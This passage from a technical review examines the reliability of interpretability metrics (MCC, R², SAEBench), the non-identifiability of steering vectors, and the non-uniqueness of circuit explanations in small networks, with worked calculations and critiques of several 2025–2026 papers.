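| Keeps some variables and drops the rest | Only those it keeps | MCC of 1, even if it keeps just one |
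| Spreads each variable over several coordinates | Every variable | MCC falls from about 0.85 to 0.65 as coordinates per variable rise from 2 to 10 |
| Mixes variables linearly into extra coordinates | The variables, up to a linear map | D rises from about 0.42 to 0.80 as coordinates per variable rise from 1.5 to 10 |
| Outputs random noise | Nothing | MCC of 0.83 with half as many coordinates as samples |

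The last failure occurs because the MCC picks the best match among many coordinates, and with few samples some of them correlate with a variable by chance. Joshi and colleagues advise against trusting the MCC when the number of coordinates m is more than a tenth of the number of samples n. This rule is crude, since in their own analysis the score for noise grows like √(2 ln m / n). With 4,096 coordinates and 500 samples, m/n is about 8, far above their threshold of 0.1, but the formula predicts a noise score of only 0.18. They also advise reporting a random encoder's score alongside the real encoder's, which is more reliable because it measures the effect of chance correlations directly.

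### Two correlated variables

We can calculate the effect of correlation by hand. Let z₁ be the disc's height and z₂ its brightness, both with variance 1 and with correlation ρ. Encoder A mixes them:

ẑ₁ = z₁ + ½z₂
ẑ₂ = ½z₁ + z₂

The covariance of z₁ and ẑ₁ is 1 + ρ/2, and the variance of ẑ₁ is 1 + ¼ + ρ. Their correlation is therefore

(1 + ρ/2) / √(1.25 + ρ)

By symmetry, z₂ and ẑ₂ have the same correlation, so this is also the MCC. Encoder B is worse. Both its outputs equal z₁ + z₂, and its MCC is √((1 + ρ)/2).

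| Correlation ρ | MCC of encoder A | MCC of encoder B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The rows use the same encoders and differ only in their data. Encoder B cannot distinguish a high, dim disc from a low, bright one, yet it scores 0.97 when such discs are rare.

Joshi and colleagues recommend R² for correlated variables. R² correctly gives encoder A a score of 1 for linear recovery at every ρ. But it doesn't reveal the problem with encoder B, whose R² is (1 + ρ)/2, or 0.95 in the last row. A better safeguard is to test on data in which the variables vary separately.

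*From Isolation to Entanglement* uses this safeguard, since concepts are uncorrelated in its test sentences. It also selects features on the training sentences and scores them on the test sentences, which largely prevents chance matches from raising the MCC. Its D scores are less reliable because D can be high for an entangled encoder with many extra coordinates. This might partly explain why steering was less selective than expected from D.

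Scores based on interventions also need checking. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited the metrics in SAEBench, a standard test suite for SAEs. Two of these metrics are based on interventions. Targeted Probe Perturbation removes the features that matter most to one class's probe and checks whether this hurts that probe more than the others. Spurious Correlation Removal checks whether removing features makes a deliberately biased probe less biased. When the tests removed 500 features, both scores got worse as the SAEs trained. With 50 features removed, the Targeted Probe Perturbation score had a standard deviation of 23% of its mean across five runs on the same SAE. The most reliable metric was the accuracy of probes that use only a few features, averaged over 113 data sets.

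### Different steering vectors, similar behaviour

Even a steering vector with the right effect may not be the only one. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that a model's behaviour cannot determine which vector represents a concept. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's logits with respect to the activations at one layer. Adding αv to the activations changes the logits by about αJv. If some other vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then

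J(v + v₀) = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect, to a first approximation. For example, if the later layers respond only to the first of two activations, steering with (1, 0) and with (1, 5) gives the same output.

The argument requires a nonzero vector v₀ that has no effect on the model's output. Because J differs from prompt to prompt, v₀ must have no effect for any prompt, a requirement the proof omits. In the last layer, no such vector exists if the model meets the diversity condition for next-token models, which is that the differences between token vectors span the whole space. Adding any nonzero vector to the embedding then changes some log-ratio. Whether such a vector exists in the middle layers is an empirical question.

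Venkatesh and Kurapath tested five traits in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. For each trait, they averaged the difference in activations over 50 pairs of contrasting prompts to get a vector v. They added a random vector perpendicular to v and used classifiers to compare the resulting texts. They measured the difference with Cohen's d, which is the difference between two means in standard deviations, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible. The average d was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen.

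They also extracted a second vector for each trait with PCA. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of −0.54, so they pointed in largely opposite directions, yet d was only 0.19. This small difference is informative only if steering changes the classifier's scores by much more.

Steering for formality moved Qwen's logits by a distance of 43.7, and adding a random perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 40.9. For truthfulness, the perpendicular vector had the larger effect (118.2 against 113.1). The random vectors therefore changed the outputs in ways that the trait classifiers mostly missed, so the experiments do not show that these vectors satisfy Jv₀ = 0. The result concerns equivalence for one trait, which is a weaker claim than identical behaviour.

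The estimate of how many directions have no effect is also indirect, because it counts the directions in which activations vary over 200 prompts, while the theory concerns the directions that affect the output. Activations from 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 directions, so most of Llama's 4,096 would look unused in any case. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not verified the link between the two kinds of direction or tested whether constraints such as sparsity would single out one vector.

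Their practical conclusion holds despite these problems. Showing that a vector makes text more polite does not show that it is the model's representation of politeness. Anyone who averages over enough contrasting prompts would get nearly the same vector, but that isn't enough to identify the concept. PCA also gives definite answers, and the Gaussian example showed that they can be mixtures of the concepts.

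### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for an exhaustive search. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute XOR from simpler steps in several ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". Explaining the network means identifying which steps it uses and which neurons carry them out.

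The team first found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR correctly on their own. For each circuit, they listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations, and found 536 on average. They then started from two candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that matched the intermediate steps. To count as a match, intervening on a step in the algorithm and on the corresponding neurons in the network had to give the same output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

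The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Training a network to compute several functions at once reduced the number, but only up to four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers contained 3,209 valid circuits. Nobody has counted the explanations for a language model, where searching for them all is infeasible.

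In the earlier cases, ambiguity arose because the latent variables were hidden. Here the researchers could see every weight and activation, but more than one explanation met the criteria for a good explanation. Preferring the simplest did not narrow them to one. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

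They also give the pragmatic reply that an explanation may not need to be unique if it lets people predict and control the network. Their example is a dispute about a method for finding concepts in activation subspaces. Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues objected in 2023 that the method's interventions could activate pathways that the model does not normally use, so that the explanation misdescribed the mechanism. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied, among other arguments, that the explanation still allowed prediction and control. Physics has a precedent in the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions.

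*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) argues that success on tested prompts does not show when a method will work on new ones. A probe that predicts refusals shows only that refusal correlates with the activations. Steering that causes refusals shows an effect on the tested prompts, but does not show that the effect will hold for a new jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's safeguards. The paper requires a claim to be the same under every explanation that fits the evidence equally well, but does not require researchers to identify one true explanation.

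Under this standard, whether an explanation must be unique depends on its use. Suppose one valid XOR circuit contains a certain neuron and another does not. Either can be used to predict the intact network's outputs, because both predict all of them. But they have different implications for whether the network needs that neuron, so someone who plans to delete it has to test the deletion itself. Similarly, any steering vector that makes text politer with acceptable side effects is adequate for that purpose, but removing its direction from the model may not remove the concept, because other directions may carry it too.
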